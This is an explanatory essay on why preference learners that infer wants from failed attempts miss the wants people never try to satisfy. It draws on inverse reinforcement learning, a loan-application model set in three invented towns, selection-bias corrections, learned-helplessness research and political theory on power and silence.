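# Wants That People Never Try to Satisfy, and Why Learning from Failures Misses Them

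## What a failed attempt shows about a want

A preference learner is any system that estimates what people want from data about them, such as a recommendation engine or a household robot that watches its owner. Here, a person wants an outcome if they value it, whether or not they act on it. Preference learners learn mostly from what people chose and got, but they can also use failures, because a failed attempt still shows what the person was trying to get. But people do not try for everything they want, and a want they never try to satisfy appears in neither their successes nor their failures.

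Two neighbours who sell cooked food from carts might want a loan for a second cart equally strongly. One gathers her papers, pays a fee and loses a morning's sales while she applies at the bank. The bank turns her down, and the other neighbour never applies.

The refused application is evidence that the applicant wanted the loan, because she gave up a fee and a morning's takings to apply, and people seldom do that for things they care nothing about. An observer who didn't know she had applied, and saw only that she had one cart and no debt, might conclude that she preferred it that way. The application also gives a rough minimum for how much she wanted the loan, since she was willing to risk that money given the chance she thought she had. This isn't proof, because she may have applied at her husband's insistence, or to find out which papers the bank would ask for next year.

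Her neighbour paid nothing and filled in no form, so she does not appear in the bank's failure record, its data on attempts that did not succeed. She had an unattempted want. Perhaps she expected a refusal, so the loan fell below her attempt threshold (how valuable an outcome must be for trying to seem worthwhile, given how likely the person thinks success is). The bank's data would be the same if she had not wanted a second cart.

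### Reading goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical name for inferring wants from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and a machine searches for the behaviour that scores highest. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the goal of the inverse problem as recovering a reward function from a set of expert demonstrations, usually by finding the function that best explains what the expert did.

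Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a reward that gives every action the same score makes any behaviour optimal, so it can't explain why someone did one thing rather than another. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and describes the extra rules that researchers add to pick one answer. A popular rule is maximum entropy, which selects, from all the patterns of behaviour that match the demonstrations on average, the one that requires the fewest further assumptions.

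A further ambiguity matters more for failures. The same behaviour usually fits many combinations of a reward and a way of planning, and a preference for simple explanations does not settle which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews their result. A woman who sends the bank an incomplete application may want the loan and be bad at paperwork, or she may be good at paperwork and want to be refused. The form does not show which is true, and we choose the first explanation because we already assume something about how people turn wants into actions.

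Children seem to make that assumption before they can put it into words. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects he had built for the study, so that no child could have seen them before. They included a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, a box with a recessed button that a stick could press, and a cylinder that would hold a loop of beads. Ten children watched an adult complete the intended act with each object three times. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times: his hand slipped off the dumbbell, the stick missed the button, and the beads dropped outside the cylinder. He showed no sign of failure in his words or expression. A third group of ten watched the adult handle the objects for just as long without trying to do anything in particular, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had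 20 seconds with each object.

Children who had seen nothing but failures produced the intended act in 40 of 50 trials. Those who had seen it done properly managed 38 of 50. Without a demonstration the rate was 24%, and after the aimless handling it was 20%. That last figure is the one to set beside the neighbour who never applied. The adult had touched the same things for the same time, but he had not visibly tried for anything, and the children who watched him were no likelier to find the act than children who had watched nobody. (They did learn something: nine of the ten copied at least one of his arbitrary movements.)

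Meltzoff then showed sixty other toddlers either a woman whose fingers slipped off the dumbbell or a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off it in the same way. Of the children who saw the woman, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine. It appears that seeing the movement was not enough and that the children had to think the mover had aims. The groups in the main experiment were small, but the difference in results was large, and the person scoring the tapes did not know which demonstration a child had seen. However, these attempts were near misses, with the goal almost in view. The adult was also acting and had no wish to open a dumbbell, so the children inferred the aim that the attempt displayed.

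### Three technical uses of failure

Roboticists first took a failed demonstration mainly as a warning. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) considered a person who tries to show a robot a task and fails, giving it an example of what not to do. The tasks were propping up a block and tossing a ball into a basket, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How robots can learn from your pathetic failures*. The title is a pun on "do not", and EPFL's *When robots learn from our mistakes* explains that the hole is the person's wrong gesture, which the robot must exclude, and the dough around it is the solutions to explore.

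Starting with two failed attempts per task, Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, fit bell curves to the speeds the person used at each position. They then replace each curve with twice a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre. The result can be lowest at the person's own movement and highest in a ring around it. The more the person's attempts varied, the wider the ring and the further the robot searches from the movements it was shown.

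Grollman and Billard argue that a failed demonstration also indicates what the person thinks success looks like, which is why their robot searches close to it. But the robot never infers the purpose of the task. Someone has to recognise when an attempt succeeds, and Grollman and Billard expect that the user will have to provide more information for movements with more dimensions.

Contrast is a different use. Shiarlis and co-authors, in work of 2016 that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* sets out, start from two piles of demonstrations, one of successes and one of failures. They describe each demonstration by features, which are numbers such as whether the robot reached the door or how many people it bumped into. The learned behaviour must match the successes on average, and it should differ from the failures. In symbols, the method maximises

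H + w·z − (λ/2)‖w‖²

where H is the entropy of the behaviour, z is the gap on each feature between the learned behaviour and the failures, w holds the weight that each gap receives, and the last term keeps those weights small. In the simpler notation of Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the solution for the failure weights is just the gap divided by λ. The procedure starts with a large λ, which lets the successes dominate, and then lowers it.

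Suppose that the successful and failed demonstrations all reach the door, but the failures bump into three people on the way and the learned behaviour bumps into none. The gap on bumping is −3, so bumping gets a negative weight. The gap on reaching the door is zero, so the failures give it zero weight. Everything the failures share with the successes, including the aim, drops out of the failure term. Applied to a bank's files, the same contrast would show what separates refused applications from granted ones, such as missing papers. Every applicant wants a loan, so that want would have to be learned from the successes.

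*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) is the work that most directly treats failure as evidence of a want. It models a person as a planner with limited foresight, who thinks a few steps ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then thinks again. One of its test worlds is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door in that direction, without noticing that it needed two more keys first, and gets stuck. To infer the goal, the program simulates short-sighted planners pursuing each gem and raises the probability of the gems whose planners would have done what the agent did. It identifies blue as the goal, although the agent never reaches the gem.

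Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added slips of action and muddled goals (an agent who means to spell "pear" and stacks "paer"), and compared the model with human judgement. In the maze experiment they analysed answers from 18 people who watched 16 animations. In one animation the agent locks itself out of reach of the red gem. People named the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent unlocked the first door, though they knew the agent would never reach it, and the limited-foresight model gave the same answer. A standard model, which allows for random slips but not for poor planning, gave more weight to the yellow gem because it was now the only one within reach. Across all the animations, people's judgements and the limited-foresight model's had a correlation of 0.87.

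The standard model's mistake matters to anyone who studies people with few options. An observer who assumes people pursue their goals competently will mistake what a person could get for what they wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask that future systems look at people's failures and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

The method can infer only goals on a fixed list, which has three goals in the maze and twenty in the largest test. It also needs the agent to move. Without observed steps, there is nothing to compare with the simulated planners, so each goal keeps the probability that the researcher gave it at the start.

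### What the field does now

Most recent robotics research on failure studies the robot's own failures. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with only successful demonstrations and collects failures later from the trained agent's own attempts. It then gives positive scores to states in successful runs and negative scores to states in failed runs, with the largest scores near the end of a run, where the goal or trap is most likely to be. *Learning from Failure* (2026) addresses the problem that failed executions "do not reveal which actions would have succeeded" by using models trained on videos of people to propose better actions at the point of failure. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), human operators take over and finish the task after the robot drops an object or misses its grasp, and these corrections improved block stacking and placement. This work improves robots but tells us little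 about any person's wants, since the person who set the task had already said what it was.

The closest current counterpart to Meltzoff's toddlers is a humanoid robot. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) give it a single video of a person failing at something. The robot imitates the usable part of the movement, up to what they call the point of no return, then works towards the outcome the person seems to have intended. They tested this on six failures filmed outside the laboratory, without showing the robot a successful demonstration.

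Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that the people in the data are good at what they do. They keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour by no more than a limit that someone must set in advance. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and they prove that a newcomer is certain to shrink it if the newcomer's limit is smaller than the share of time spent in situations and actions that nobody had visited before, divided by the number already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered ten and the newcomer spends a fifth of the time elsewhere, the limit must be under 0.02, on a scale where all the rewards add up to one. A thousandth loan application that resembles the other 999 does not meet this condition, because it covers nothing new. Kim and colleagues also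 warn that the usual likelihood methods tend to give higher rewards to whatever people in the data do often. This is a poor rule where people avoid the things they expect to be denied.

Schwarzer and colleagues go furthest in reducing what the learner needs from a person. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards and let it learn whatever link exists between them. The behaviour can be a very poor attempt, or even a gesture that points to the goal without pursuing it. But there must be some behaviour, and it must be the same kind in training and in use. A network trained on people who acted has no examples of people who wanted something but did not act.

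The word "failure" has acquired another meaning in research on language models. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct the rewards behind a model's training from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Their failures are the pairs that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or scores as nearly equal. Giving those pairs extra weight is useful because it rules out some wrong reconstructions. But these failures don't involve anyone trying to get something and not getting it. A claim that a system "learns from failures" could refer to pairs like these, a robot's mistakes, or a person's failure to get what they want. Only the last is evidence about what a person wants, and only if the person tried.

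### Three cases behind a missing attempt

The neighbour who never applied has a want she has not pursued. She would take the loan if the bank offered it, and she may think about the second cart every day.

A seller may once have planned to open a shop, seen no way to do it, and now hope only for a better umbrella over her cart. Philosophers call this smaller want an adaptive preference, meaning a preference that has adjusted to what a person's circumstances allow. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, traces the idea to Jon Elster's account of sour grapes, in which a fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster held that people do this unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what they cannot have. Amartya Sen made the related point that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what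 we are pained not to get".

A third seller grew up where nobody borrowed from a bank or owned two carts. She has never thought of doing either, so she never formed the want. She is unlike Elster's fox, which wanted the grapes at first, because she has given nothing up. Serene Khader's definition, which Robeyns also reports, covers both women because it does not require an earlier, larger wish. Under this definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and if we do not think the person would have formed it under better ones.

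The claim that someone wants a loan but has not applied is about her mind today. The claim about the seller who gave up on the shop is partly about her past and partly about whether she would want a shop again if one became possible. The claim about the woman who never thought of borrowing can only be about what she would come to want in other circumstances, and it is much easier to get wrong. Nobody could use the bank's files to tell any of these women from a seller who is content with one cart.

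## Why failures cannot reveal a want nobody pursued

Trying costs something, and people usually have a rough idea of the cost and of how likely they are to succeed. A simple rule describes the decision. A person tries when

p × V > c

where V is how much she values the outcome, p is her believed chance of getting it, and c is what the attempt costs her, in the same units as V. Dividing by p gives the attempt threshold, c/p. If applying for a loan costs a seller one day's takings and she thinks the bank grants half of all applications, she will apply if the loan is worth more than two days' takings to her. If she thinks the bank grants one in twenty, it has to be worth more than twenty days' takings.

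Few people do this calculation, and many would also count the embarrassment of being refused as a reason not to try. But the rule only has to be roughly right to create a gap in the record. People try less often when they expect less from trying, so when the odds are poor, only the strongest wants are recorded.

### Three towns

Take three invented towns with 1,000 market sellers each. An application costs 1 everywhere, and the sellers know the bank's true approval rate.

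In town A, 600 sellers want a loan. Sixty of them value it at 30 and the other 540 at 10. The bank approves half of all applications, so the threshold is 2, all 600 apply, and the bank refuses 300. The sellers in town B want loans just as much, but the bank approves only one application in twenty. The threshold is 20, so only the 60 sellers who value a loan at 30 apply, and the bank refuses 57 of them. In town C, the bank also approves one application in twenty, but only 60 people want a loan, and all of them value it at 30. They all apply, and the bank refuses 57.

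| Town | Want a loan | Believed chance | Threshold | Apply | Refused | Refusal rate | Want a loan and have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.5 | 2 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 300 |
| B | 600 | 0.05 | 20 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 597 |
| C | 60 | 0.05 | 20 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57 |

From town A to town B, the refusal rate rises while the number of refusals falls. A manager who counts refusals to find unmet demand would send money to town A, although nearly twice as many people go without in town B. If the approval rate in B fell to 3%, the threshold would rise above 33, nobody would apply, and the bank would refuse no one. The refusal rate is a better warning sign than the count, but it is also 95% in town C.

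The bank's files for B and C are identical because the 540 sellers who make the towns different have never applied for a loan. Each town's files hold 60 applications from people who value a loan at 30, with three approvals and 57 refusals. Another ten years of files would repeat the pattern, and a longer application form would only add detail about the same 60 people.

Poor odds do make each attempt better evidence of how much the person wants the thing. An application in town B shows that the applicant values the loan at more than 20, while one in town A shows only that she values it at more than 2. A learner in town B therefore knows more about the few people who apply, but much less about everyone else.

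### Not trying is also a choice

The 940 sellers who stayed away in town B also made a choice, and choices reveal preferences. We can use the attempt rule to work out how much their choice reveals. A seller who considered applying and decided against it must value the loan at no more than c/p. If the cost c is 1, that limit is 2 when she puts her chance p at 0.5, 20 at 0.05, and 1,000 at 0.001.

In town A, this bound is tight. The 400 sellers who did not apply value a loan at 2 or less, so it would be fair to say that they don't much want one. In town B, sellers who did not apply could value a loan at anything from 0 to 20, including the 10 at which 540 people actually value it. A seller who thinks she has one chance in a thousand might want the loan thirty times as much as anyone in the three towns and still not apply. Not applying therefore reveals almost nothing about how much deprived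 people want something, though it is informative about people who are free to try. Even the loose bound assumes that the seller considered applying, so it does not cover someone who has never thought of borrowing.

A learner could find out p, for instance by asking sellers about their chances. It would then know how loose the bound is, and so how little to change its estimate when someone stays silent. It still would not know V, because in both B and C it could conclude only that V is 20 or less.

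Economists do routinely calculate values from how often people act, so it is worth seeing where their numbers come from. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and the machine-learning versions of the method. A standard model in both fields adds random noise of a known shape to each person's decision. For a single decision to apply or not, their formula becomes

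log(applicants ÷ non-applicants) = (pV − c)/σ

where σ is the size of the noise. In towns B and C, 60 people apply and 940 do not, so the left side is −2.75. If we set σ at 0.1, V comes out at 14.5. If we set it at 0.3, V comes out at 3.5. Whichever we choose, the model gives both towns the same answer, although the true average over all the sellers is 7.2 in B and 1.8 in C. The data supplied one number, and the assumption about noise did the rest.

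Rawat and Rust show that this is a general problem. By their count, a model with two situations and two possible actions has eleven unknowns, covering rewards, beliefs and patience, while observing behaviour gives two numbers. Researchers can sometimes get around this if they already know one of the unknowns. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve, because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Researchers can't make a similar assumption about the loan, because the want is what they are trying to find out.

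The usual shortcut is to assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Even if it holds, the learner has to know the reward of one action in every situation, as an anchor. For loans, the obvious anchor is to score not applying as zero for everybody, which treats a seller who is happy with one cart the same as a seller who is miserable with one. If the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. A good fit is poor evidence that the rewards are right because, as Rawat and Rust point out, scoring each action by the logarithm of how often people take it will always fit.

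### Why more records do not help

No method, however clever, can find a trace of the 540 sellers in the files. This follows from a proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), although the paper is about a different subject, language models that read a person's diaries and messages. It examines whether a long enough archive determines what the person would prefer to do. Suppose that two possible worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, but the person's preferred action differs between them. Then any procedure that uses only the records is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

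For the proof, call the two actions a₀ and a₁. The probabilities that the procedure picks a₀ and that it picks a₁ cannot add up to more than 1. Since the records are the same in both worlds, these probabilities are the same too. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or less, and in the world where that action is the right one, the procedure fails at least half the time. Adding records from the same source does not change the argument.

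Suppose a learner reads the files and answers "600 people want loans" with probability 0.9. It will be right nine times in ten in town B and wrong nine times in ten in town C, because it receives the same files in both. A learner with good reason to think towns like B are more common could do better on average, but that reason would have to come from outside the files.

Alpay and Alpay present the result as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about goals and planning, not as new. They also list what would break the tie: reliable statements from the person, interventions, or a justified reason to rule out one of the worlds. Without one of these, their ideal procedure returns "unresolved". They distinguish this from advising the person to wait, since waiting is an action that she might or might not prefer. A learner faced with town B's files should likewise report that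 it cannot tell 60 from 600, rather than report 60.

The theorem matters because such pairs of worlds are easy to build. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. If she notices only half of her successes, she will treat an option that succeeds 80% of the time exactly as a fully attentive person would treat one that succeeds 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, when the two people start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their actions have identical probabilities however long anyone watches. An observer who began with even odds that the person was biased would still have even odds at the end.

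This means that behaviour may not reveal p either, which affects the bound c/p. If the bank approves one application in ten but a seller hears about only half of the approvals, she could act just like a well-informed seller whose bank approves one in twenty. The learner could not tell whether better information or a higher approval rate would get the seller to apply.

Interventions can help, but only if the competing explanations predict different reactions. Biechy and colleagues let the observer force a run of failures. Someone with confirmation bias explains away the bad results and sticks with the failing option, while an unbiased person gives it up. This test can't distinguish the person who misses half of her successes from an unbiased person, since both register failures correctly and give the option up.

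Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, finds the same kind of ambiguity in a setting closer to current AI training, where people compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing an answer are

default + attention × difference in value

where the default is any pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value. Suppose people pick each answer half the time. The answers may be equally good. Or one may be better by 4 while people give the comparison an attention of 0.5 and have a default pull of 2 towards the other. Xing proves that for any values at all, and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. Even if we set every default to zero, any values that put the more popular option of each pair ahead will still fit, given suitable levels of attention.

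Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The distinction applies to attempts as well, because the attempt rule likewise has a multiplier, p, that shrinks an outcome's value before it affects behaviour. Xing calculates that the number of choices needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of attention. A tenth of the attention therefore requires a hundred times the data, and at zero attention no amount of data is enough.

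### Keeping every value that fits

A learner that cannot pick one answer can keep all of them, as Kim and colleagues do with their limit on how far each person may fall short of the best behaviour. For a seller who did not apply, staying at home falls short by pV − c whenever that is positive. If we write ε for the limit and leave aside the way Kim and colleagues scale their rewards, the method keeps every value up to

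(c + ε)/p

With no allowance for error, this is the bound c/p again. The approach doesn't require an invented number, but it can lead a learner to rule out the true value. Suppose a seller values the loan at 10 and thinks her chance is 0.05, but the learner assumes that she, like everyone in town A, has a chance of 0.5. With ε set at 1, the learner keeps values up to 4 and discards the correct one. To keep 10, it would need to set ε at 4 or more. Kim and colleagues' guarantees require limits wide enough to include the true reward, and they admit that in practice nobody may know what the limits should be.

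The set also contains useless rewards, such as one that scores everything equally, so Kim and colleagues suggest ways to narrow it. One is an optional penalty on rewards that rank options nobody took as the best. This penalty makes sense for a robot, which might otherwise infer that the purpose of a task is something no demonstrator ever did. It would be a mistake in town B, because it favours the explanation that the 540 silent sellers do not want loans.

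Their experiments show that many imperfect demonstrators can reveal more together than one can alone. In a simulated grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew about just one shortcut and ignored the rest. Under the reward learned from one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour scored 0.389 below the maximum. With all twenty, the shortfall was 0.043. A maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward to the pooled behaviour, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. The demonstrators could fill one another's gaps because each shortcut had been used by at least one of them. But people who face the same barrier tend to leave the same thing untried.

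### Heckman's correction

Economists have long worked with data that exist only for people who took some step. Wages are the classic case, since researchers can see what people earn only if they work, and those who don't work might have earned quite different wages. James Heckman published the best-known remedy in 1979, in an article later reprinted as *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 2013). He treated the bias as a missing variable, which a researcher can calculate and add to the analysis.

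To use it on loans, the bank would need two things beyond its failure record. It would need a measure of how much each applicant values the loan, such as the highest interest she would accept. It would also need a census of all the sellers, because the method compares applicants with people who did not apply. The first step is to estimate from the census how likely each seller was to apply, given facts such as her age and how far she lives from the bank. The second is to relate the applicants' values to their characteristics, with one added term:

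average value among applicants = a + bx + s × φ(k)/Φ(k)

x stands for the characteristics, b for their effect in the whole population, and a for the overall level. The score k is higher for sellers who were more likely to apply. φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and Φ(k) is the area under the curve to the left of k, which equals the chance of applying. The ratio φ(k)/Φ(k) is about 0.1 where 95% of people apply, 0.8 where half do, and 2 where 6% do, as in towns B and C, so the correction is larger where fewer people apply. Its strength, s, depends on how closely the unmeasured reasons for applying correlate with the unmeasured reasons for valuing a loan.

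It is hard to separate s from everything else. If the same facts determine who applies and how much people value a loan, the added term is just another function of those facts. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, explain that Heckman's model can still give an answer in that case, though it can perform badly, because it assumes that the unmeasured factors follow a joint normal distribution. The standard advice is to find something that changes whether people try without changing what they want.

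Differences in distance from the bank could reveal how the two towns differ. Suppose that 100 sellers in each town live next door to the bank, so that applying costs them 0.4. Their threshold is then 8, so people who value a loan at 10 apply. If these sellers want loans as often as everyone else, 60 of them apply in town B and 6 in town C, and the files now differ. But if living next door had reduced the cost only to 0.6, the threshold would be 12, and those sellers still wouldn't have applied. The difference in cost has to be large enough to make some people apply who otherwise wouldn't. It also has to be unrelated to what people want, which would not be true of distance if ambitious traders took the stalls near the bank.

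Variables that affect who is observed but not the outcome being measured are rare in empirical work, according to *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024). Researchers sometimes create one instead. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) describes a housing experiment in which DiNardo and co-authors randomly varied how hard interviewers tried to reach participants, which changed who answered for reasons unrelated to their answers. Experiments that change people's chances of success, or the money or effort an attempt takes, apply the same principle to attempts.

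Kim and Lee's method does not need such a variable. It requires at least one characteristic that varies smoothly, such as age, and the chance of applying must depend on the characteristics in a sufficiently irregular way. The method can then recover b, the differences between kinds of people, but it cannot separate a, the overall level, from the selection bias, so Kim and Lee set a to zero. This is a serious limitation for unattempted wants, because we might learn that older sellers value a loan more than younger ones without learning whether either group values it at all.

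The earlier methods that Kim and Lee cite for recovering the level need a variable that affects only whether people apply. They also rely on what econometricians call identification at infinity, which requires the data to include people who were almost certain to apply, because selection can't distort the average for a group in which everyone applies. There is no such group when a barrier holds everyone back.

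Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, checked corrections of this kind against nearly complete data. Before 2007, 64% of students in Michigan took a college entrance exam. The state then made it compulsory, and the rate rose to 99%. Garlick and Hyman applied eight methods to the incomplete earlier scores, each with three different sets of background information, and compared the results with the later scores. They used the driving distance to the nearest test centre and severe weather just before the exam dates to predict who would take the exam without predicting how well they would do.

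The more flexible corrections usually did better than those that assumed bell curves, but no better than an ordinary regression that ignored selection. Heckman-type corrections that left out distance and weather usually did worst. Garlick and Hyman found that the bell-curve assumption was false in their data and that the term added by the correction was almost indistinguishable from the students' other characteristics. The poor results did not come from weak variables or a lack of selection to correct. Using richer background information generally helped more than refining the correction.

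Garlick and Hyman warn that other data may behave differently from Michigan's. Michigan was also an easier case than town B, because almost two thirds of the students had taken the exam by choice, while 6% of the sellers had applied for loans. Garlick and Hyman's main measure of success also left out the overall level, a, which is the number a learner would most need to tell town B from town C.

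## How deprivation stops people trying, and the signs it leaves

The attempt rule assumes that a person knows about an option, has some idea of the odds, and decides whether trying is worth it. Deprivation can stop people before they reach that decision, and it can also change how likely they think success is and how much they think they would lose by trying. Anyone looking for missing wants needs to know which happened, because each requires different data.

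### Five places where an attempt can stop

Some people do not know the option exists. Hoxby and Avery (2012), in *The Missing "One-Offs"*, studied American school-leavers with very high marks and low family incomes, most of whom apply to no selective college. They found that these students are unlikely to meet a teacher or an older schoolmate who went to one. The students have presumably heard of Harvard, but they may not know of less famous colleges that would suit them. A researcher could ask them to name the colleges they know, without reading out a list, since people often recognise a name they would never have thought of.

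A person may also know about an option but think it is closed to her. A market seller may believe that the bank lends only to men, or only to shopkeepers with a lease, and so put her chance of a loan at zero. To tell whether she is mistaken, the researcher needs to compare her account of the rules with the bank's real rules. If the bank does exclude her, she is right, and a leaflet about its loans will not help her.

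Others think success is possible but unlikely. Hoxby and Avery argue that poor students with top marks have no reason to expect failure at selective colleges, because those who apply get in and graduate at high rates. Researchers can compare a person's own estimate of her chances with the success rate of similar people who tried. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the people who tried may have had good reasons to expect to do well.

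People may not try because they expect it to be too expensive or too humiliating. Selective colleges typically cost poor students less than the colleges they apply to, because of financial aid. But when they apply, students do not know for certain what aid they will get, as Dillon and Smith (2013) point out in *The Determinants of Mismatch Between Students and Colleges*. A high price makes a place less worth having rather than making it harder to apply, but it still keeps people away. A market seller may dread being refused in front of her neighbours more than losing a morning's takings. A researcher would have to ask what people expect to lose by trying, including the good opinion of others, and compare the amount they expect to pay with the real price.

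Asking can be dangerous, too. Suppose a seller wants to report a market inspector who takes bribes. She values being rid of him at 20, thinks a complaint has an even chance of working, and would spend 1 on filing it. By the attempt rule she should complain, since 10 is more than 1. But she also sees a one in ten chance that he will find out and take her stall, a loss of 120. If q is the chance of retaliation and D the damage, she complains only when

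p × V > c + q × D

and 10 is less than 13. If the city made complaints free, the right-hand side would still be 12. She would stay silent, and the city might conclude that nobody minded the inspector. Better evidence would be what happened to people who complained before, and how many more complaints arrive when people can leave out their names.

One person may have several of these reasons at once. A seller who learns that the bank does lend to women may still feel unable to face the loan officer. A researcher who tested only the effect of the information would wrongly conclude that she didn't want the loan.

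### Learned helplessness

People and animals sometimes stop trying even when success would be easy. The best-known demonstration is a 1967 experiment, which Maier and Seligman (1976) describe in *Learned Helplessness*. The experiment used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group lay in a hammock and could turn off electric shocks by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group received the same number, length and pattern of shocks as a partner in the first group, but pressing its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box with two compartments, where it could end the shock by jumping over a barrier.

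The dogs that had controlled their shocks jumped readily, as did those that had never been shocked. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control never escaped. Both shocked groups had felt the same shocks, so pain alone could not explain the difference.

The pattern seen in the eight dogs also appeared in a larger sample. Between 1965 and 1969, researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. About two thirds did not learn to escape, and the rest behaved normally. Of several hundred dogs without that experience, about 95% learned efficiently. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before they reached the laboratory explained the exceptions in both groups.

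The dogs still wanted to get away. If an experimenter opened a door on the far side of the box at the end of a session, a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often bound across to leave. The dogs had also tried to escape at first. In the first trial, a typical dog ran about frantically for half a minute before it lay down and whined, and in the next it struggled for a few seconds. An observer who arrived after that would have seen no attempts. Similarly, a bank's files could show no attempts by sellers if the files begin ten years after the sellers gave up on the bank.

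In rats, the effect depended on how much work escape took. Rats that had received inescapable shocks pressed a lever as readily as other rats when one press ended the shock, but they did badly when it took three. In a human version using loud noise, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) report that people who had been unable to stop the noise tended to sit through later noise they could have stopped. Instructions that made the outcome seem to depend on chance also made people passive.

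Maier and Seligman's original explanation was that the animals had learned that nothing they did made a difference. They defined control by comparing two probabilities, the chance of an outcome if the animal acts and the chance if it does not. When the two are equal for every action, the animal has no control. The attempt rule could ignore the second probability because banks do not lend to people who haven't applied. Where things sometimes arrive unasked, a better rule is

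(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

with p₁ the believed chance if she tries and p₀ the believed chance if she does nothing. Suppose officials hand out market stalls as they please, and a seller thinks she has a 30% chance of getting one whether or not she asks. She will not ask, however much she wants a stall. A survey that asked only about her chances would record 30% and leave her silence unexplained.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their account. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, set out the newer view that passivity is the default reaction to a long run of bad events, and what animals learn is that they have control. In rats, inescapable shocks strongly activate brainstem cells that release serotonin, and this produces the passivity. If the rat can end the shocks, circuits at the front of the brain detect this and quieten those cells. These circuits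 also respond differently to later shocks. When researchers activated the brainstem cells with drugs, rats that had received no shocks behaved as if they had been through inescapable ones. The older theory had also struggled to explain why the effect faded within two or three days, since learning usually lasts longer.

The revision changes what a researcher should look for. If people stay passive because they have learned that trying is useless, a good question about their chances should reveal that belief. If passivity is the default, they may hold no such belief, and the researcher should find out whether they have ever had much success in changing their circumstances. But this work is not enough to diagnose a silent market seller, because the brain evidence comes from rats, mostly male, and the effect lasts for days, while poverty can last a lifetime.

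### Is silence consent?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether people who do not complain are content. John Gaventa studied this question in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area of Kentucky and Tennessee. According to *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper on his study, a multinational corporation called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal. The valley had great mineral wealth, but people there faced unemployment, malnutrition and black lung disease. In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) asked why they put up with it.

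His answer, as Gaventa (2020) restates it in *Beyond the Prepositions*, had three parts. Elites won the decisions about resources. Over time, they also used their position to keep awkward issues off the agenda. People came to feel powerless and accept how things were.

Gaventa took this scheme from his supervisor, Steven Lukes. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes argued against colleagues who looked for power only where they could see a conflict. He thought the most effective use of power was to stop conflict from arising, by shaping what people notice and want until they can't imagine an alternative or think the existing order is natural. If so, a researcher who finds no grievances has not shown that people agree with how things are.

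Nelson Polsby had already objected to this kind of reasoning. Countless things fail to happen in any town, and he thought it inappropriate for outsiders to pick the ones that matter when the residents have not. He would accept outcomes that many residents wanted but did not get. He thought his side's methods had a reasonable chance of finding these if people had openly pursued them, so he would trust the record of failures. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and we cannot tell which.

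Lukes replied that the difficulty of showing that power was at work does not prove its absence. But he accepted that anyone who claims power silenced people must give grounds for thinking they would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify what stopped them. Claims about wants that people never try to satisfy should meet the same two requirements.

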